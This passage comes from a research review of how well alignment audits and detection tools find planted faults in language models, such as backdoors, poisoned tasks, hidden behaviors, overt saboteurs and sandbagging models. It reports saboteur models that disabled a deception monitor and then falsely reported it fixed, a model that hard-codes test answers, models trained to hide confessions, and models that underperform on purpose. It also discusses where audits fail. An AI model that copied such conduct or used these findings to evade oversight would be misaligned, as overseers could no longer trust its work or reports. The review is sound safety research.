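When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate of 2.2% can produce more false alarms than correct ones. For example, if 1 in 100 models had this backdoor, checking 10,000 models would produce about 85 correct alarms and 217 false ones.

The method failed on all 48 backdoored models trained with LoRA. The same reviewer did better with a list of tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely on six example tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 trained with LoRA. Bulut had designed the weight summary around this kind of backdoor. With the weight summary, the reviewer never detected a backdoor that changed one character of the address.

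*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows why clean fine-tunes are useful for comparison. The paper scores each token by how strongly the weight change acts on it. Raw scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78, so they mostly reflected the base model. Once each score was compared with the usual range in clean fine-tunes, a token from the trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

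### Poisoning a whole task

Sun and colleagues studied poisoning that makes a model insert certain content whenever it performs a particular task. They trained 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama 3.1 8B and half on Qwen2.5 7B. Each was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. Their auditor can see the outputs of the suspect and base models and has a list of 141 tasks that includes the poisoned one.

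The method first measures how much the suspect model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's on each task, and selects the three tasks with the largest differences. It then samples 90 responses per task and looks for a string that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's responses but in none of the base model's.

The method identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the models it got wrong hardly showed the planted behavior. It was right for 45 of the 53 Llama models that inserted the content at least 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

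It flagged one of 30 clean models, because that model's dialogue summaries kept using the phrase "make sure". With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. Both steps help keep false alarms down. When the method tested all 141 tasks instead of three, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Without the comparison with the base model's responses, the second step flagged 28 of them on at least one task.

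Access to the models' internals did not help. Differences in output probabilities placed the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, while two measures of internal activity did so for only 25 to 29. When the researchers also compared the internal activity with that of clean fine-tuned models, the task reached the top three for all 108. But in three matched pairs, one of these measures also ranked the task first in a clean model trained on it, so it could not distinguish poisoning from ordinary learning.

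### The studies compared

| Study | What the auditor has | Planted fault | Detection or localization | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Suspect model | Backdoors with trigger phrases | Detection: 36 of 41 | No false alarms |
| Hughes and colleagues | Suspect model, suspected behavior, list containing the trigger | Backdoors with four behaviors | Localization: trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Matched controls, but no verdict per model |
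| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Suspect and base models | Five backdoors | Localization: behavior in top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Same-prompt controls exposed two misleading results |
| Kumar | Both models, labeled inputs | Insecure code in "2024" | Localization: one feature active on 25% of triggered inputs | No clean fine-tune |
| Kassem and colleagues | Both models, often the fine-tuning data | Ten narrow fine-tunes without triggers | Localization: relevant feature in 10 of 10 | Two identical models only |
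| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Both models, clean fine-tunes | Backdoors with trigger phrases | Localization: trigger token first in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 flagged after rescaling |
| Bulut | Both models, clean fine-tunes, intended change | Redirected web requests | Detection: 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 flagged |
| Sun and colleagues | Outputs of both models, list of tasks | Poisoning of a whole task | Both: correct task for 117 of 216 | 1 of 30 flagged |

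The success rates are not directly comparable because some faults were much easier to find than others. Poisoned examples made up 40% of Kumar's training data but less than 5% of the data used by Sun and colleagues, whose method also had to determine whether each model was poisoned.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites proofs that an attacker can backdoor some kinds of network in ways that no efficient test of the weights can detect. These proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly. For attackers who can only poison the training data, the paper cites an argument that if a model can learn to recognize a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct what the model learned.

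## Do alignment audits find behavior that was trained in on purpose?

Alignment audits find some trained-in behaviors almost every time and nearly always miss others. In AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 language models, an automated auditor identified the hidden behavior in 35.5% of its investigations by chatting with the model and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. In separate tests, a human auditor with an automated assistant caught three models that openly sabotaged their developer's work, while a team of human auditors did worse than chance on models that concealed their abilities.

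### How a blind audit works

In these audits, one team trains a behavior into a model, and a team of auditors investigates the model without knowing how it was trained. The auditors may have to name the behavior, or only decide whether the model has a certain kind of fault. Either task is harder than the one in ToxScreen, where the auditor knew which behavior to look for and had a list of strings that included the trigger.

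The first games of this kind used human auditors. According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective in one game, but in another, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that underperformed on purpose. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, but a language model can start each investigation with no memory of the last, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

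### The models in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional model called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the context. For example, one model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

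The researchers trained each behavior into models in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior, and these descriptions were enough to produce it.

Many of the models then described their hidden behavior when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess, again in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates replies from which another language model has removed the confession. With a method called KTO, the training data also include the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO reduced confessions more. The researchers ended up with 56 models, one for each combination of the fourteen behaviors, the two ways of training them in and the two ways of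 training against confession.

All 56 models showed their behavior more often than the original Llama did, but this is a weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller model, Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the original Qwen had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The main AuditBench results use the Llama models, which may show their behaviors more strongly. But if some of those also show their behaviors only weakly, there is very little in them for an auditor to find.

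The benchmark also contained an accidental fault. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behavior, they found that models trained with KTO often continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. This happened because an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The results below come from the corrected version.

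### The automated auditor and its tools

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits its ten guesses for another language model to judge. The auditor investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

The auditor can always chat with the model and give it general instructions. Most of the additional black-box tools are ways of getting the model to produce text that it would not produce in an ordinary chat:

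- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message.
- Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, with no chat format.
- Petri, a separate auditing agent, holds test conversations with the model in advance. The auditor can read the 50 that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior.

The first three also have an assisted version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the auditor receives all the results at once.

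| Tools in addition to chat | Investigations that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion didn't help at all until a second model wrote the prompts. Success rates also varied widely between behaviors. With chat alone, the auditor identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but its habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. The Petri conversations lowered the overall success rate, and the auditor identified the animal welfare concern in only 37 investigations, but it identified the habit of agreeing with mistakes in 41.

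### Why the training method matters so much

Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the model had learned from documents and supervised fine-tuning had suppressed its confessions. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and then received KTO training. On these models, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did only 2.1 percentage points better.

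Assisted text completion shows the difference most clearly. It found 86.6% of behaviors in the document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% in those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's strange behavior can produce more such text when given an opening line. The tool may be recovering the training data more than observing the behavior. A model that acquired an unwanted behavior in some other way might have no such documents to reproduce.

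Assisted user sampling had a similar advantage with the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the tool made this model write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated people from different companies and discovered the favoritism. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 of the version trained on demonstrations, even though supervised fine-tuning had taught both versions not to confess. It rarely succeeded with chat alone, and no white-box tool helped.

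### Where white-box tools helped and where they hurt

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools. Sparse autoencoders turn a model's internal activity into named features, and the logit lens turns it into likely words. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in sentences. The other two tools steer the model by changing its internal activity as it writes.

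For honesty steering, the researchers record the activity at the end of an honest answer and at the end of a dishonest one. The difference between the two is a direction v, which they add to the activity a at every position in the text:

a′ = a + 0.75v

They chose a factor of 0.75 because a larger one revealed more but made the replies less coherent. The other steering tool uses the difference between replies that open like a confession and replies that open in an ordinary way.

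The table gives the average effect of the five tools compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles and steering with confession openings were the most useful. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any group, though sparse autoencoders helped with individual behaviors. Even on the easiest models, honesty steering was 11 points worse than chat alone. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false admissions.

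How the researchers developed the tools could explain part of the pattern in the table. They adjusted the settings on 12 of the 56 models. All 12 had supervised fine-tuning against confession and none had KTO training, so the tools may suit the first two groups better for that reason alone.

The poor result for honesty steering also seems to be specific to this version of the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a redesigned version on the document-trained models and reports that it found the hidden behavior in 83% to 91% of investigations, compared with 35% to 39% for the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The paper attributes the gain to applying the direction differently and using better examples of honest and dishonest answers. The redesigned tool did about as well as assisted text completion on the same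 groups of models, so the AuditBench results do not show that white-box tools are inherently worse. But the test did not include the models trained on demonstrations, on which most of the other tools had failed.

### How lenient are ten guesses?

Allowing ten guesses makes success considerably easier. The 14 behaviors include four that anyone familiar with chatbots might suspect in any model: flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes, self-promotion and trying to form an emotional bond with the user. An auditor who submitted the same list of common flaws every time, including these four, would be right about 4 of the 14 behaviors, or 29%, without examining any model. The 35.5% for chat alone is less impressive by comparison, although such a list would probably not include excessive concern for animal welfare.

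A useful control would be to run the auditor on the original Llama and count how often its ten guesses happen to match each behavior. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) uses a stricter rule for an auditor of PRISM-4 models. The auditor reads the model's answers to a set of questions and must either name the single most likely behavior or conclude that there is none. Like a real auditor, it can therefore report a behavior in a clean model by mistake.

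A list of ten guesses with only one right answer is still useful if the developer can test each guess easily. The developer could also repeat the audit. If each investigation independently has a 50% chance of finding the behavior, at least one of three would find it 88% of the time, but the developer would have up to 30 guesses to check.

### When good evidence doesn't lead to the right answer

A tool can produce clear evidence of a behavior without helping the auditor find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They noticed it because they also evaluated the tools separately from the auditor. In one of these evaluations, a language model that knew the hidden behavior judged whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it. This is much easier than the auditor's task, which is to work out an unknown behavior from the evidence.

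In the best cases, the auditor follows up on what a tool shows. One model expresses skepticism about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In investigations of the easiest version, the auditor identified this behavior in 1 of 16 with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared.

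The auditor did even better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 investigations with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of assisted prefilling and assisted text completion. The researchers had adjusted their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the improvement might be smaller on a model they had never examined.

The auditor failed to use similar evidence about a model that cheats on programming problems. When a problem is impossible, this model writes code that returns the expected answers to the known test cases, and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the hidden behavior. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model's solutions worked on inputs other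 than the test cases.

Auditors can fail to use black-box evidence too. One model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries of its Petri conversations described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) and missed the behavior.

The auditor never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The assisted tools avoid both problems by producing many varied prompts in one step. A more capable auditor might not need this help, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

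A tool can also draw attention away from better methods. Auditors who read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as auditors who only had chat. Half of those who read the summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. That idea matched none of the 14 hidden behaviors, and auditors who only had chat almost never raised it.

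### Catching models that sabotage openly

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audits would notice a model that was working against the company. The auditors had a simpler task here, which was to judge whether each of five models was a saboteur. The researchers fine-tuned three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. One learned from examples of blatant sabotage, such as deleting files. The other two learned mostly from subtle examples, and one of these also learned from documents that gave it a motive. The researchers did not train any of the three to hide from an audit.

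The two benign models were the starting model and a version trained on documents about how Claude should behave. In a separate check, the benign models never unmistakably sabotaged work, while all three saboteurs sometimes did.

The audit ran Petri with the same settings as a real audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

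Some of the evidence was clear. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for deception and other misbehavior. The saboteur removed the patterns that the program searched for, which stopped the crashes but left the program unable to detect anything, and then reported that the problem was fixed.

### How averaging hid the evidence

The automated agent's overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The agent almost always flagged the evidence against the other two in the individual transcripts, but left it out of the overall report.

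Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that a benign model's 2,100 transcripts have an average score of 2 out of 10 for concerning behavior. A saboteur has the same scores except in 20 transcripts, which score 9 instead of 2. Its average is

2 + (20 × 7) / 2,100 ≈ 2.07

Ordinary differences between models could easily be larger than 0.07. But a person who sorts the transcripts by score and reads from the top will see the 20 incriminating ones first. Bowman did much the same, and high scores for bizarre behavior were especially useful for finding incriminating transcripts.

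The choice of benign models made the average scores less informative, because both behaved worse than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the public version. The agent's result of one out of three therefore depends on how much general misbehavior obscured the sabotage.

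The saboteurs were also easier to catch than the researchers had intended, because they sometimes sabotaged programming work unrelated to Anthropic. The audit still found examples from models that blatantly sabotaged less than 1% of a sample of outside users' coding sessions. But it missed that one saboteur, when the researchers gave it the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

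Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. A model might recognize an audit and behave well until it was over. It might also deliberately work slightly below its ability, so that each failure looked like an honest mistake. No single transcript would then reveal the sabotage, so an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. The researchers have not seen their automated agents make such comparisons effectively.

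### Models that hide what they can do

Human auditors have tried to catch deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, and did badly. Sandbagging matters because developers test models for dangerous abilities, and a model that does poorly on purpose could seem safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare two sandbagging models and three benign ones. Each sandbagging model performed normally only when its input contained a secret password, so the researchers could confirm that it still had the ability.

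The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without being allowed to train them, then another 80 when training was allowed. Their judgments counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or higher for a sandbagging model and at 50% or lower for a benign one.

| Model | Type | Auditors' estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
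| Oak | Sandbags on one test of hacking skills | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

Cedar was hard to catch because its wrong answers closely resembled those of a smaller, weaker model. The benign models looked suspicious partly because the first team had trained odd habits into two of them to cause false alarms. Maple sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Deception probes correctly responded to one sandbagging model but also responded to the double negatives. The auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, although doing so would have improved their predictions somewhat.

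Training was the most effective method against sandbagging. After fine-tuning on one correct answer from a test, each sandbagging model recovered its full performance on that test. But some benign models improved too, perhaps because they learned from the example what a good answer looked like, so training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The auditors ran out of time before trying it on the hacking test, where it would probably have exposed Oak.

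This game was more adversarial than AuditBench, because the first team chose the models and tests with the aim of defeating the auditors. A model that accidentally learned to sandbag might be easier to catch, especially if it wrote out its reasons.

### An audit that missed its target

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a more recent exercise in which the audit failed to detect the trained behavior. Researchers had trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several separate sessions with the same memory file. They chose this behavior because it would be difficult for an audit to detect, and did not train the model to deny it.

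Earlier exercises had gone better. Human investigators found the hidden objective, the fault that researchers had worked hardest to conceal. In a test where the unusual behaviors came from instructions instead of training, an automated agent identified 7 of 10. One that it missed was a model doing poor research on purpose, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In another exercise, the audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as less well aligned than the comparison models. A short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four. The comparison models also showed some concerning behavior because of how the researchers had trained them, but less than the four misaligned versions did.

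The missed model resembles the image classifiers trained without images of backpacks, which Denain and Steinhardt's visualizations did not distinguish from normal ones. In both cases, the fault appears only under conditions that the auditor's tests rarely or never create. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits may miss behavior that is rare or absent both in the tests and in its trial use of a model.

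Anthropic's other safeguards include monitoring of models in use, which detected the harmful behavior, and monitoring of training data, which flagged the examples that had taught it. Anthropic also notes that its employees did not use models in the way that triggered the behavior. However, it considers such use plausible, and a new tool could make it common after an audit ends.

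## How far can results on planted faults be trusted for real ones?

A tool's failures on planted faults are better evidence of how it would do in practice than its successes are. Some planted faults are unrealistically easy to find, and how easy they are depends heavily on how researchers train them into the model. Many tests also use too few models to show that a tool has a low error rate, even on the kinds of faults researchers planted.

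### The case for transfer and the case against

The argument for relying on these tests is that a tool that misses a known fault can't be trusted to find unknown ones. If a heat map doesn't highlight a timestamp that the network is known to use, a doctor has no reason to expect it to reveal an artifact that nobody has noticed. This argument holds only if the model really has the planted fault, and only for similar faults, since a heat map that can't reveal a model's reliance on a blurred background may still reveal its reliance on a hospital tag.

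A tool's success on planted faults carries over to real ones less well than a failure does. Researchers often plant a fault by training a model on thousands of examples about a single subject, which may make the fault easier to find than one the model picked up from scattered hints in a huge dataset. The planted fault may also be narrower, or the model may store it differently. Much of the disagreement is about whether a tool responds to the fault itself or to traces that the planting left.

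### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces in 33 fine-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, which made them misbehave more widely, and six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers written by another model.

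The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the two models' middle-layer activity:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the models even where that subject didn't come up. When the researchers translated δ into its 20 most closely related tokens, between 20% and 80% of them were relevant to the fine-tuning at the most revealing position. The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the model's activity while it answered unrelated questions. The model trained to love cats brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

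They then gave this information to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, and graders scored the agent from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required only the rough topic of the fine-tuning, while a 4 or 5 required more specific details.

| What the agent had | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 82% | 24% |
| Traces and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no traces | 39% | 1% |

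The traces clearly helped, but the 91% reflects a lenient standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the agent could score 2 by saying that the training data was about cooking.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by always preparing for that subject, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lies along δ with the original model's:

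h′ = h_fine-tuned − P(h_fine-tuned − h_original), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary web text, which fits the explanation. The third became slightly worse at it, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on that model.

Broader training left much weaker traces. When the researchers compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training, they found little or no trace of that training. They lacked the original chat data and used a public dataset instead, so they could have missed something subtle. Models fine-tuned on images from a particular field, such as food or medicine, left traces of intermediate strength. A tool that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on planted faults but find almost nothing in a model that developed an unwanted behavior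 during broad training.

### Does mixing in unrelated data help?

An obvious remedy is to broaden the training data. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 invented documents about a false fact. Adding a tenth as much web text as documents substantially reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting. But the mixed data also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in one small Llama model, so some of the traces may have faded because the fault itself was weaker.

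In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms (models with a planted behavior) of about 1 billion parameters each. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in most cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

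Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect when the faults' strength was held roughly constant. Across eight comparisons, activation oracles' accuracy fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. This supports the idea that weaker faults explain some of the earlier drop, although the two studies also used different tools.

Mixing can also add traces of its own. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that adding chat data made a model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. They advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, while Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues' models showed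 almost no activity traces before mixing, so there was little for mixing to remove.

### The training method changes the result

Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between training methods even among models that showed a quirk equally often. Their most realistic method repeated the direct preference optimization (DPO) stage of a public model's original training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They changed some of the data to include the quirk, so the model learned it along with everything else. Activation oracles and steering nearly always did worst or second worst on these models.

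Quirks were even harder for the tools to identify when the researchers planted them by a less expensive method. They had a model with a quirk (the teacher) write answers, then trained a clean model from another family (the student) on those answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in students 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The rate was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. Students may be harder to interpret because they learn the quirk from answers in the teacher's ordinary style rather than from stylistically odd training data.

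No simple correction would make results from one training method apply to another. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. In AuditBench, too, audit success depended strongly on the training method. By contrast, Szablewski and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data made little difference to their results, though they checked this for just one quirk.

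Planting can also make a fault harder to detect. Wang and colleagues reexamined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that many had lost general ability during training. The logit lens revealed more about the planted quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A tool might therefore do better on an undamaged model with a real fault than on a damaged one with a planted fault.

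The pattern was less consistent in 163 models that Wang and colleagues trained to give biased medical answers. The tools found more about the bias in race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models that had kept more of their chat quality. These are correlations, so they don't establish that the loss of ability changed what the tools could find.

### How strongly the fault is trained in

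Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that training a backdoor into a model more strongly does not consistently make it easier to detect. They tested three detectors on small text classifiers with working backdoors, some trained at the usual intensity and others more lightly or more heavily. In 12 of 18 comparisons, the lightly trained and heavily trained backdoors were both harder to detect than those trained at the usual intensity.

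In one case, a detector that had learned from clean and backdoored models trained in the usual way was tested on backdoored models trained differently, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero. The study covers only one small model and two datasets, but a benchmark that uses a single training intensity cannot show how a detector would do at others, and a real fault could have any strength.

### Testing tools on faults that nobody planted

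Researchers can also start with models that already exist and measure what is wrong with them. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Their makers were not necessarily trying to change anything related to safety, but fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as customer-service conversations, can still weaken its refusals.

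Yoshida and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models and their originals on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. If an original model averaged 1.6 on requests about hacking and its fine-tuned version averaged 2.1, the shift would be +0.5, so fine-tuning would have made the model less safe in that category.

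They used these measurements to train an introspection adapter, a small addition that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behavior has changed. Earlier adapters learned from planted behaviors instead. The new design also processes the original model's activity separately from the changes that fine-tuning made. It could describe shifts in models and safety categories not in its training data, and generally did better than the earlier design.

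This is closer to a real audit because the researchers did not choose the faults. But they could check the adapter only against changes that existing safety tests measure. A developer could run those tests directly, though that would take more resources. The results don't show whether the adapter would detect something that no test covers, such as a hidden loyalty to a company.

Accidental faults could provide more test cases. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that a data error had taught some of their models to write the user's next message. If developers kept such models, researchers who hadn't been told about the fault could test whether their tools find it. However, these would only be faults that someone had already noticed, so the hardest ones to detect would probably be missing.

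### What does catching 3 out of 3 prove?

Even if planted faults were perfectly realistic, a perfect score on a few models would allow a high error rate. Suppose a tool misses a fraction m of all faults. The probability that it finds all of n randomly chosen faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m at which a perfect score would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

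| Faults tested, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

Treutlein and colleagues' audit caught all three overt saboteurs and cleared both benign models. At 95% confidence, it could still miss up to 63% of such saboteurs and falsely flag up to 78% of benign models. The weight comparison that ranked a trigger token first for all 14 backdoors could still miss up to 19% of similar ones. The true rates could be much lower than these limits.

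The calculation also treats each model as an independent test. The three saboteurs started from the same model and learned from overlapping kinds of data, so they provide less information than three unrelated ones would. Similarly, 59 models with the same fault and different random seeds would show that a tool finds that fault reliably, but would show very little about whether it finds other faults.

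The bounds also assume that planted faults come from the same population as real ones, and nobody has a random sample of real faults to check this against. Suppose a tool finds 95% of faults that resemble the planted ones but only 20% of the rest. If half of all real faults resemble the planted ones, the tool finds 57.5% overall, and testing it on more models with the same kind of planted fault would not reveal the problem. Success on planted faults also would not rule out the provably undetectable backdoors mentioned earlier.

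### What an alarm or a clean result means

As Bulut's results illustrated, most alarms can be false when faults are rare. The same kind of calculation shows how much a clean result means. Suppose 1% of models have a certain fault, and a tool detects 90% of them and gives a false alarm for 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
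| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. Among the models without an alarm, 10 of 9,415 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.1%.

A clean result is much less reassuring if the tool misses more faults than its developers think. If its miss rate were 63%, the upper bound after catching 3 out of 3, it would miss 63 of the 100 faulty models, and a clean result would lower the chance of a fault only from 1% to about 0.7%.

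A second tool can make alarms more reliable. If its error rates match the first tool's and the two tools' errors are independent, it will confirm 81 of the 90 correct alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the confirmed alarms will be correct. But two tools that both react to harmless fine-tuning will often raise the same false alarms, so the second may add very little.

### Designing a more convincing test

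A more convincing test would plant many different behaviors and train each one in several ways. At least one method should spread the behavior through broad training data, as Szablewski and colleagues did. Training on another model's answers could be a substitute that needs fewer resources. Researchers should also vary how strong the behavior is and report results for each strength, so readers can see at what strength a tool starts to fail.

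Wang and colleagues describe an inexpensive way to vary the strength, which is to average the weights of the faulty model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_faulty

The model has the full fault at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. In one of the researchers' models, the planted bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but its frequency fell below their minimum at q = 0.6 and lower. A model whose fault was weakened this way may differ from one that learned the fault only weakly, so a good test would include both kinds.

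Before the audit, the researchers should confirm that each model shows the planted behavior when it should and not otherwise, and has kept its general abilities. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier projects with planted behaviors. All 11 reported how often the behavior occurred, but only four fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none fully reported tests of chat quality.

Each faulty model needs a clean control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Researchers should measure false alarms on clean models that they didn't use to set the alarm threshold. The auditors should not know how many models are faulty, and should be allowed to answer that a model has no fault. The final test should include behaviors and training methods that the tool's developers have never seen.

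Tests should compare the tools with simple methods, such as chatting with the model or reading its reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' audits, an agent without access to the model's internals did better on models whose reasoning mentioned the planted bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). A more complex tool is worth using only if it finds faults that such methods miss.

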